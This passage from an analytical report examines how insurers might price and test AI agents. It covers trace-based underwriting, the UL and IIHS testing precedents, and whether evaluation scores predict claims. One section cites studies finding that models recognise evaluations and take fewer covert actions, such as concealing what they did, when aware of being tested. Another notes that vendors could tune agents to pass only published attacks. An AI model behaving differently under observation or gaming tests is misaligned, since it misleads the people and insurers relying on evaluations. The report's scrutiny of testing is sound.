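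AIUC doesn't appear to publish a schedule that converts AIUC-1 results into prices. In the Deploy Securely podcast episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, AIUC's standard lead, Emil Bender Lassen, discussed how the standard drives the insurance rate.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

Actuaries have not settled how to price insurance for AI agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li sees two main difficulties: agents leave thin records of what they did, and they may behave differently when given the same task twice.

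Better records would help with the first. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Binyan Xu and three colleagues propose a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's actions during one task, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The method prices each combination of customer, task and trace separately, because the same action can have very different consequences. Deleting a database, for example, costs almost nothing in a test environment but could be disastrous at a bank.

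A fixed set of rules turns each trace into an expected claim. The rules sort the agent's actions into types and give each action five scores: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the logs would link a loss to it. The score for reversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data gets a total of zero. The rules then combine the actions into one risk score for the whole trace, which gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, and convert that into a probability of failure. Finally, they calculate

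expected claim = probability of failure × attribution × insured share × average loss between the deductible and the limit

Attribution is a discount for losses that would be hard to trace to the agent. The insured share is the portion of losses the customer hasn't agreed to bear.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that repairs code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check things and have a risk score of zero. Editing the code scores 0.081, and the migration, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. Under the rules, the whole trace has a risk score of 0.290 and a 22.1% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

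The premium has three parts:

- $6,776 for the expected loss plus 5%
- $5,498 for tail risk, which is 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases
- $50 for administration

The total for one ten-step task is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss. The paper assumes that an engineer's review costs $80, so having an engineer check the migration before it runs would be much cheaper. Under the example's control rule, the system would raise an alert at that step.

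The example also shows how much the price depends on small choices in the rules. The paper's general rule gives extra weight to the average of the riskiest fifth of actions, which here means two actions, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging both actions would reduce the probability of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

### How well trace pricing works

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks, comparing it with a flat premium, under which every customer of the same AI product pays the same amount per task. The flat premium was wrong by $17,700 on average, and the trace-based premium by $569.

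The flat premium is a weak baseline because it ignores the type of task. In the simulation, expected losses are about $75,200 for financial work, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support tasks, and $300 for documents. A flat premium at the average of $19,900 overcharges customers with low-risk tasks by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharges financial customers by about $55,000. An insurer could correct most of this by asking what the agent does, without examining any traces.

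A bigger problem is that the simulation creates both the traces and the losses from the same hidden probability of failure, which it draws for each task. The action scores are that probability plus a little random noise, and the "true" expected loss is that probability multiplied by an average cost. The $569 therefore shows that the method can recover an expected loss from scores that were built to contain it.

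The method did much worse on real traces. On 5,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks attempted by AI agents, it predicted which tasks failed with an AUC of 0.637. Given one failed task and one successful task, it would rate the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same traces reached 0.676, but Xu and colleagues prefer their method because customers and claims staff can check its reasoning. The overall risk score used in the premium reached only 0.548 by itself.

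Failing a coding task is also very different from causing an insurance claim. Most failed tasks only leave a bug unfixed, while an agent that completes its task might delete a customer's files in the process. In some customer-service tasks, agents fail when a company's rules stop them from acting, so the failed traces can be the ones with the fewest risky actions.

Xu and colleagues also had an expert review the labels that the rules gave to 300 of the coding traces. The expert accepted 295 unchanged. This suggests the labels are sensible, but the expert saw each suggested label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. Each trace also had an explanation of how a loss could occur, which the expert fully accepted for only 53.7% of the traces and partly accepted for the rest. Nobody could compare the labels with actual losses because there were no claims.

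Suppose the rules give a type of database migration a 22% chance of failing, but the real chance is 2%. The expected loss should then be $584, not the $6,453 implied by the rules. A pricing method that matched the rules would have an error of zero in the paper's tests and still overcharge customers by a factor of 11. An expert reading the logs would probably agree that the migration was risky, so the insurer would discover the mistake only by insuring many migrations and seeing how few led to claims. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results are useful for comparing policies but do not provide final insurance rates.

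### Using traces to prevent losses

An agent's traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. In tests by Xu and colleagues, accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged because pricing doesn't make an agent safer. The researchers therefore tested a rule that pauses an agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. On 1,000 SWE-smith traces, the rule reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100.

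| Rule | Tasks reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,100 |
| Review whenever the agent deletes data, changes a database or makes a payment | 25.7% | $5,000 |
| Review when a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | $3,100 |

The comparison suggests that reading the whole trace can direct reviewers to the right tasks better than a list of dangerous actions can. The 72% figure is less reliable because, although the traces are real, the losses and the share of each loss that a review prevents come from the same rules as before. Nobody reviewed the tasks while the agents were running to see what a reviewer would have caught.

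Better information also doesn't guarantee that an insurer can pay its claims. In another simulation, with no outside capital or reinsurance, premiums that included the 30% charge for tail risk covered claims and administration in 23.8% of cases. Raising the charge to 100% increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and restricted permissions. The more kinds of action an agent can take, the more past traces an insurer needs to tell which ones predict losses. The bank's customer-service agent could qualify if the bank kept its permissions stable. A general assistant that can use any program on an employee's computer would not qualify, because its past tasks may have little in common with its next one.

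## Insurer-founded testing: Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Other insurers paid for safety tests before AI insurers did. In 1894 fire insurers funded a small laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1959 car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which now crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues cite UL as a precedent for AI standards and want insurers to set up a body like IIHS to study the risks of AI agents. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* uses the same two examples.

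### Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting was still new in 1893, when more than 100,000 bulbs lit the Chicago world's fair. The city's fire insurers worried that the wiring would set the buildings on fire, and William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected it. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire.

The following year Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, names two insurers' associations as the first sponsors. Scientific American's *Safety science expands to meet global threats*, an article sponsored by UL, adds that equipment manufacturers paid for early experiments. The laboratory first tested asbestos paper that its maker claimed would neither burn nor absorb water. Merrill couldn't make it burn, but it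 absorbed water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation.

In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of products that had passed its tests. UL still uses the same basic method. It writes a standard, tests a sample against it and, if the sample passes, lists the product and lets the manufacturer use the UL mark.

Some products took years to pass. Electric irons became popular after 1912, but early models often started fires. Wernick reports that UL did not list one until 1926, when a manufacturer submitted an iron that controlled its own temperature. Until then, people bought unlisted irons, so the list alone did not keep dangerous products out of homes.

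Passing a laboratory test also doesn't guarantee that the factory will keep making the product the same way. A manufacturer might use a cheaper switch or thinner wire a month later. UL began inspecting factories in 1905, starting with a maker of fire extinguishers, and by 1907 it had inspectors in 67 cities.

Insurers stopped paying for UL in about 1916, when manufacturers' fees began to cover its costs. Its commercial part is now a company, UL Solutions, with revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 33% of that came from ongoing certification, which includes factory inspections of certified products, compared with 28% from initial certification tests.

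UL Solutions has been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024. A nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, controls most of the votes, and another nonprofit, UL Research Institutes, controls UL Standards & Engagement. The company's managers also have outside shareholders to satisfy, and the manufacturers whose products it tests are its customers. These pressures could tempt it to pass a doubtful product, but doing so would put at risk a mark that appears on billions of products and the government credentials it needs to do much of its work.

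### How a voluntary list became a building requirement

At first, no law required manufacturers to meet UL's standards. Building and electrical codes later imposed that requirement. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes the model codes on fire and electrical safety. CSIS explains that a model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it, but governments almost always do because insurers consider the codes in their grading and pricing.

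The National Electrical Code requires certain products to carry a listing from an approved organisation, such as UL. An electrician who installs an unlisted product may fail the building inspection. Public authorities, not UL, have the power to approve products for use, and they often ask for a test by UL or another laboratory first, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on UL.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when damaged wiring produces sparks, went through this process quickly. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the code required the device from 1999. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by government engineers that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. They also report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

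The fall is weak evidence for the standard. Wiring and appliances changed in many other ways over those 23 years, and many older homes never had the device installed. A better study would compare similar homes with and without it.

### How IIHS tests cars

IIHS doesn't charge manufacturers for certification. Its member insurers have contributed about $600 million over the years to the institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

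According to Lawfare, insurers modeled IIHS on an academic project that reported how people were injured in crashes. Carmakers had voluntarily fitted safer door latches in response to its findings.

IIHS is older than the first federal vehicle standards, which took effect in 1968, but it didn't begin rating cars until 1995, well after the federal government started its own crash-test programme in the late 1970s. VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, an article about AIUC, nevertheless credits insurers with developing crash-test standards years before government mandates. Ratings that began in 1995 can also explain very little of the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, part of which Transformer credits to IIHS.

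In the first IIHS test, a car travelling at 40 mph hit a barrier that overlapped 40% of its front, as if it had struck a similar car coming the other way. Instruments inside a dummy measure the forces on it, and engineers measure how far the car's structure intrudes into the cabin. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that technicians also put greasepaint on the dummy's head and legs to see what they hit, because a taller person could be injured in a crash where the dummy had a near miss. IIHS gives each car an overall rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

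HLDI instead collects evidence from insurance claims, which it has matched to car models since 1972. It publishes the losses for most models on US and Canadian roads. IIHS's *Who we are* lists six types of cover in these statistics, including collision, property damage liability and medical payments.

Claims reflect the drivers as well as the car. Suppose owners of a sports car make eight collision claims a year per 100 cars, and owners of an estate car with the same crash ratings make five. An insurer should charge the sports car's owners more, even if their driving explains the whole difference. But the carmaker couldn't tell from the claims whether its design was at fault. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* gives driver behaviour as the likely reason that sports cars have higher death rates than ordinary cars. Crash tests remove that influence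 by putting every model through the same crash.

### Do drivers of better-rated cars survive more often?

Most of the studies that compare ratings with real crashes come from IIHS's own researchers. They measure deaths and serious injuries, not insured losses.

In one of the first studies, Charles Farmer (2005) examined crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good in the original front test and one rated poor. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 91%. The design is strong because both drivers were in the same crash, so the road and weather were the same for both. Across all types of crash between such vehicles, the odds were 34% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

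The side test has stronger support. In 2011 Teoh and Lund found that drivers of good-rated vehicles had a 70% lower risk of dying in a side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 64% lower with an acceptable rating and 49% lower with a marginal one. Automotive Fleet reports that the study used crashes from 2000 to 2009 and included only vehicles with side airbags for the head and torso. Without that restriction, the airbags alone might have explained the result.

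The differences are much smaller for the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. In Teoh and Monfort's *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (2023), drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones, and drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11% less likely, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. An insurer that gave a discount for a good rating but not an acceptable one would be rewarding a difference of about one percentage point.

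For rollovers, IIHS measured roof strength as the force a roof could withstand divided by the vehicle's weight. IIHS (2008) told the US Senate about a study of almost 23,000 rollovers of midsize SUVs, which adjusted for the state, the vehicle's stability and the driver's age. Each one-unit increase in the strength-to-weight ratio was associated with a 34% lower risk of fatal or incapacitating injury in midsize SUVs and a 22% lower risk in cars. The federal regulator, NHTSA, estimated a smaller reduction, 14% lower odds of severe injury, but it counted only people who stayed inside the vehicle. Its estimate therefore leaves out the injuries that stronger roofs prevent by keeping some people from being thrown out.

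### Separating ratings from regulation and general progress

In June 2026, IIHS estimated how many lives its ratings had saved in total. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put the number at 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. They used this formula for each test and year:

lives saved = deaths × E × (G now − G at the start) ÷ (1 − E × G now)

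E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated vehicles than in all other rated vehicles, and G is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, E is 20%, and G has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 160 ÷ 0.82, or about 195 lives saved.

| Test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved | Lower death rate in good-rated vehicles (belted / unbelted) |
|---|---|---|---|
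| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% / 44% |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% / 58% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% / 36% |
| Small overlap front, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% / 25% |
| Small overlap front, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% / 16% |

The formula assumes that the share of good-rated vehicles would not have risen without the tests. This overstates the effect of IIHS's tests, because cars were also improving for other reasons.

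Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the effect of regulation by counting only vehicles with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year, only those with side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps a driver avoid skidding. These restrictions lowered the estimate from 54,887 lives to 52,937. Separating belted from unbelted occupants lowered it further to 48,352, partly because this step excluded deaths where belt use was unknown.

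General progress in vehicle safety is harder to separate from the effect of the ratings. Good-rated vehicles tend to be newer, and newer vehicles crash less. NHTSA estimated that a car from the 2000 model year had a 30% chance of crashing in its first 100,000 miles, compared with 25% for a 2008 model. The lives-saved study measures deaths per registered vehicle, so a car that avoids a crash because it has better brakes would make its crash rating appear more effective.

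This problem can be large, as the small overlap test shows. In the lives-saved study, good-rated vehicles have a 20% to 25% lower death rate than all other rated vehicles, including acceptable ones. Teoh and Monfort, who adjusted for more factors, found only a 12% difference between good-rated and poor-rated vehicles, and acceptable vehicles were almost as safe as good ones. A comparison that includes acceptable vehicles should therefore give a difference smaller than 12%. The 3,592 lives credited to the driver's-side test may be about twice the true number.

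About half of the total comes from the moderate overlap test. The closest controlled comparison for that test is Farmer's 34%, which was not statistically significant. The side-test estimate is more convincing because it agrees fairly well with the earlier study.

*Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* compares 2010–2020 models that had stability control with 1990–2003 models. In the newer group, the death rate was 52% lower in frontal impacts with trees and 64% lower in rollovers involving trees. But the newer cars also had better airbags, stronger roofs and stiffer cabins, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stability control from that of crash ratings.

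NHTSA has mostly avoided dividing the credit this way. In 2024 it estimated that half a century of safety improvements had saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. It attributed no additional saved lives to any testing programme after the first few years of its own crash tests, because it had already counted the improvements under particular technologies.

IIHS relies partly on timing to argue that its tests, and not just federal rules, made vehicles safer. By 2012, when the government added a test in which the side of the car hits a pole, about 90% of vehicles rated by IIHS already had a good side rating. Timing is weaker evidence for roofs, because a stricter federal rule appeared in 2009, the same year as the IIHS test. Schumacher and colleagues describe that rule in one place as similar to the requirement for a good rating and in another as enough only for a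 marginal rating. The difference matters because the IIHS test deserves less credit for stronger roofs if the first description is right.

### Designing for the test

The clearest evidence that carmakers responded to the ratings is that some of them strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested.

IIHS introduced the small overlap test because people were still dying in frontal crashes even though almost every new car had a good rating in the older test. At first the test covered only the driver's side, since every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

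In 2016 IIHS ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the Toyota RAV4's structure intruded 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and that its door opened. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. Regulation and general progress would not explain why a carmaker protected one front seat so much better than the other.

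The carmakers weren't necessarily acting in bad faith. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. IIHS also repeated the older, moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run a moderate overlap test on that side, so carmakers had a reason to strengthen both sides.

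IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017. A similar gap appeared in the back seat, where the original front test had no dummy. When IIHS added one, only two of the first 15 small SUVs tested earned a good rating and nine were rated poor, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*.

A vendor of AI agents could similarly adjust its agent to resist the attacks in a published test while leaving it weak against others. A tester could check for this by also using unpublished attacks, much as IIHS crashed cars on the side its test had not covered.

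### What manufacturers gained by passing

Lower insurance premiums seem to have played only a small part in either case.

The main reward for UL certification was access to customers. Trout and colleagues report that retailers and wholesale buyers look for the mark on electrical appliances and that insurers treat it as a sign that a risk is insurable. Where a code requires a UL listing, the manufacturer has little choice but to get one. A test can cost several thousand dollars and take six months, but a manufacturer that can't sell to shops or builders would lose far more. UL Solutions lists a reduction in required testing among the risks to its business, which suggests that much of its work depends on such requirements.

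In the early 1920s, aeroplane owners needed a UL certificate to get insurance. UL certified 35 aeroplanes, and the federal government then took over responsibility for air safety.

Carmakers gained mainly through sales. IIHS says manufacturers design with the tests in mind because buyers check the ratings, Automotive Fleet reported. About a third of vehicles earned a good rating in the first two years of the side test, and by 2011, 78% of current designs did. A premium discount would have been a weaker incentive because the driver receives it, while the carmaker pays for the redesign. If stronger steel costs $40 a car and saves its owner $20 a year in premiums, the owner comes out ahead after two years, but the carmaker benefits only if buyers notice the saving when they choose a car.

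The insurers' return is hard to calculate. IIHS (2026) values the lives saved at $538 billion, almost 900 times what insurers contributed. But that figure measures what society would pay to prevent the deaths, while insurers benefit only through fewer or cheaper claims. The calculation also leaves out what carmakers spent redesigning their vehicles.

For AI vendors, too, testing may matter more for winning sales than for lowering premiums. AIUC told VentureBeat that its independent tests helped Ada, which sells customer-service agents, win a deal with one of the five largest social media companies. This is the tester's own account, but the benefit it describes is reassuring a buyer rather than getting a discount from an insurer.

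### How well the comparison fits AI

AI agents differ from toasters and cars in four ways that matter to an insurer.

A car's structure usually stays the same for years, so one rating can apply for years. IIHS's poor rating for the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. UL's inspectors can compare a product on the assembly line with the one that passed. The vendor of an AI agent, however, can replace the underlying model overnight for every customer at once. Trout and colleagues call the comparison with electrical appliances imperfect for this reason. UL's factory visits are still a useful precedent because UL keeps checking a product after it passes.

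**AI tests are harder to repeat.** IIHS can crash two cars at the same speed, with the same overlap and the same kind of dummy. Results still vary randomly, and IIHS thought this might explain the small differences between the two sides of the Tucson. An AI agent also varies from one attempt to the next, but testers can deal with this by repeating the attempt many times. Attackers are a bigger difficulty, because someone trying to steal refunds will keep changing tactics until one works, while the obstacle in a crash test stays the same. Testers have to add new attacks to keep up, which makes it hard to compare an agent's scores before and after the change.

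**Insurers have no shared record of AI claims.** For cars, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) had been collecting claims for 23 years when IIHS published its first crash ratings. IIHS could match deaths to ratings because the federal government keeps a census of fatal crashes and HLDI's software can work out a vehicle's make, model and year from its identification number. By 2018, 77% of registered vehicles had a front crash rating, according to HLDI's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019).

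Researchers would need about 1,900 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in death rates between two equally large groups of cars. AI insurers would need a similar number of claims to detect a 12% difference in claim rates between certified and uncertified agents, and no single insurer is likely to have that many soon. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. Insurers would also need a reliable way to record which model, tools and safeguards each agent had at the time, since agents have no equivalent of a vehicle identification number.

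**AIUC both tests AI agents and arranges their insurance.** IIHS and UL don't sell insurance, though IIHS depends on insurers for money and UL depends on the manufacturers it tests. IIHS doesn't sell cars either. It publishes poor ratings as well as good ones, so a buyer can see that the RAV4 did badly on the passenger's side, whereas a buyer looking for a certified AI agent sees only the ones that passed.

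## Do AI evaluation scores predict insured losses?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of insured AI systems' test scores with their later claims, mainly because AI agents still have almost no claims history. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, by contrast, could check its crash ratings against a national record of road deaths. Some insurers may have private records of AI claims, but for now anyone who prices an AI policy from test results is assuming that the results predict claims.

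*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* describes a simulation that connects evaluation scores to insured losses. It converts the outcomes of tasks that AI agents attempted, such as updating a record or drafting an email, into gains and losses for imaginary companies. The researchers fixed the conversion before comparing companies with and without insurance, which makes that comparison fairer. But they chose the conversion themselves, so the simulation can't show how much failed tasks cost real companies.

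### Four steps from a score to a claim

An AI agent's evaluation score can predict insured losses only if the score reflects how the agent behaves in use, the agent's failures harm somebody, those harmed make claims, and the policy covers the claims.

The bank's agent in the earlier example handles a million conversations a year and fails in one test conversation in 1,000. If real use resembles the test, the agent fails 1,000 times a year. Perhaps 100 of those failures cost a customer money, 10 of those customers claim, and the policy covers eight of the claims. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the forecast of eight claims could be wrong by a factor of 16 at worst, or about four if the errors are independent and partly cancel out.

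An evaluation score can be useful to an insurer even if it doesn't accurately forecast losses. If banks whose agents fail less often reliably have fewer claims, the insurer can rank banks by score and use its own claims data to decide what to charge each rank. The ranking will mislead the insurer if customers differ too much in the steps between a failure and a claim. A bank whose agent rarely fails but can move money may have more claims than one whose agent often fails but only gives out opening hours.

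### How well tests describe an agent in use

Benchmarks are the furthest from real use. Trout and colleagues report that benchmark scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and reliability have improved steadily with each generation of models, but they call benchmarks imperfect proxies for reliability. They also warn of saturation, when most models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. An underwriter who sees one model score two points higher than another therefore often can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

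A high average score can also hide unreliable behaviour. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of a bank's tasks. One always fails at foreign-currency transfers and does everything else correctly. The other fails at random on one in ten attempts, whatever the task. The bank can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it foreign-currency transfers, but no similar restriction would make the second agent reliable. Testers can tell the two apart by giving each agent the same tasks several times, which many benchmarks don't do.

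Trout and colleagues cite 2026 research that found agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability (their consistency, robustness and predictability). This could make scores and losses rise together. For example, a bank that used an old model only to answer questions about loans might let a new model approve them because it completes harder tasks, even though it is hardly more consistent.

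Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed this by asking models to tell test transcripts from real ones. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as concealing what they had done, when they were aware of being evaluated. This is more worrying for an insurer than ordinary measurement error because it tends to make agents look safer than they are. One precaution is to send test requests through the same channel as customers' requests, in the same style. Another is to have people check a random sample of the agent's real conversations and compare the failure rate with that in the test.

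### What a clean test result can rule out

Suppose the bank's testers run 3,000 conversations and find no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations would still get through 3,000 tests without a failure about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, a result with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates higher than about 1 in 1,000. More generally, when there are no failures, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

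| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

An agent with no failures in 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which was enough to justify the $300,000 premium in the earlier example. More testing would help, but if each test conversation costs 10 cents to run and check, three million of them would cost $300,000, as much as the premium.

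The underwriter still needs a single failure rate for the pricing formula. Zero is too low, and 1 in 1,000 is the top of the range. An underwriter who started by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely would estimate 1 in 3,002 after 3,000 clean tests, or about 333 failures per million conversations. One who started by believing that most such agents fail less than once in 100,000 conversations would have a much lower estimate, which the tests would barely change. When failures are this rare, the starting assumption can affect the price more than the test does.

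The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations. Testers often run each scenario many times. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the agent gets each scenario either right every time or wrong every time, the bank in effect has only 100 tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million conversations. An underwriter should ask how many different scenarios the testers tried, as well as how many tests they ran.

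### Why an attack success rate is not a frequency

Attackers, unlike ordinary customers, choose their questions to make the agent fail. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks on the bank's agent and two succeed, a success rate of 0.2%. A criminal who tries 1,000 attacks of similar quality has about an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then repeat it. If the attack works 500 more times in the week before the bank notices, the criminal will have succeeded at least 501 times in 1,500 attempts, whereas a forecast based on the 0.2% rate would have predicted about three successes.

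Cybersecurity researchers have met the same difficulty. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, discusses a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that sets out basic protections. The study used four invented companies and a random sample of 200 known software flaws, 137 of which could have affected them. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. According to the review, the controls would probably do much worse in practice, because real companies often install updates late and real attackers pick the flaws that best reward their effort. Only about 5% of all flaws are ever exploited, so a random sample is a poor guide to the ones a company will face.

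Red-team results are more useful to an underwriter as a measure of how hard the agent is to break. If skilled testers needed 200 hours to find their first successful attack, criminals may target a bank that is easier to attack. The underwriter would also want to know how quickly the bank would notice a successful attack and how much money the agent could move before then.

### From a failure to a covered claim

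Tests of AI agents usually count failures without measuring the harm that would follow. A test for hallucinations, for instance, might count every false statement as one failure, though the cost of a false statement depends on who reads it and what they do next. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that cost the airline only CAD 812. Trout and colleagues describe a lawsuit against Google in which Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that false claims in an AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

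Many people who suffer a loss never make a claim. The bank's customers may not notice an error, or may complain and accept a refund. If the bank's deductible is $25,000 and it settles each complaint for $200, its insurer may never hear about the complaints. An insurer comparing scores with claims would then see no difference in claims between an agent that causes five such complaints a year and one that causes 50. The claims data would be misleading if the second agent is also more likely to cause a large loss.

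The bank must also be able to show what happened. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on how well the organisation limits what the system can do, whether its records would let somebody reconstruct a loss, and whether it has insurance for that kind of loss. A company can have strict limits and a policy written specifically for AI losses, yet keep such poor records that a loss is "insured in principle but unreconstructable in practice". To avoid this, the bank would need logs that connect the agent's output to the user's identity, the tools the agent used and the resulting change in the bank's systems. Testing the agent's answers wouldn't show whether the bank has these logs.

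The last step is whether the policy covers the claim, and cyber insurance gives some idea of how often that might happen. The Geneva Association (2026) cites a global study in which cyber insurance covered 92% of the potentially covered losses that customers reported. It also reports that British insurers paid more than 90% of car claims, about 70% of home claims and a little over 50% of legal expenses claims. The cyber figure probably overstates the share of all losses that are covered, since customers who knew they weren't covered had little reason to report anything.

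No comparable figure exists for AI, and how well evaluation scores predict insured losses will depend heavily on the policy. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Two banks with the same agents, scores and accidents could have very different insured losses if only one bank's policy had such an exclusion. A study of test scores would therefore have to compare customers with similar cover.

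### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have had longer to find out whether security tests predict claims. Marsh McLennan, which owns the insurance broker Marsh, can compare its clients' security with their claims and has published several studies. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* used ratings from Bitsight, a company that assesses organisations' security from the outside. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* reports a similar study of its own ratings. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* used clients' answers to a security questionnaire, and Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) describes an update of that work.

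| Evidence compared with claims | Sample | Main result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight's ratings, 2018–2021 | 12,000 organisations, of which 2.35% a year had an incident | The lowest-rated were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as the highest-rated | Bitsight sells the ratings |
| SecurityScorecard's ratings, 2019–2021 | About 12,000 organisations, of which 3.1% had an incident | Seven factors correlated with incidents | SecurityScorecard sells the ratings |
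| Marsh's questionnaire, 2020–2021 | Not stated | Organisations without one control were 5.58 times as likely to have an incident | Marsh sells insurance and advice on risk |
| Marsh's questionnaire, 2025 update | Thousands of organisations | Three improvements each went with a 9% to 13% lower risk | The same |

The Bitsight study has the strongest design. Marsh McLennan took each organisation's rating at the beginning of a year and then counted the attacks that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer during that year. It kept its claims data from Bitsight, which limited Bitsight's ability to influence the result. Risk rose with each step down the ratings:

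| Bitsight rating | Risk of an incident compared with the top group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

These differences are large enough to matter for pricing, but they describe groups, not individual companies. If 2% of the top group had an incident in a year, the figure for the bottom group would be 9.6%, so more than 90% of the worst-rated companies would have none. The study is based on only about 375 incidents across almost 16,000 company-years. When Marsh McLennan looked at individual security measures, the risk sometimes appeared to fall as the grade got worse. The firm attributed this to chance and averaged some of the grades together.

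Company size could explain part of the pattern. In the SecurityScorecard study, 1.6% of organisations with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those with more than $1 billion. That sixfold gap is wider than the one between Bitsight's best and worst ratings. Large companies have more computers that could fail or be attacked, so they may get lower ratings and have more incidents for the same reason. The Bitsight study doesn't report any adjustment for size. Insurers already know their customers' revenue, so they need to know how much a rating improves predictions based on it.

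Measures of a company's security sometimes add little to predictions based on its size. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web hosting companies. The number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. If AI agents are similar, the number of conversations an agent handles may predict insurance claims much better than its test score does.

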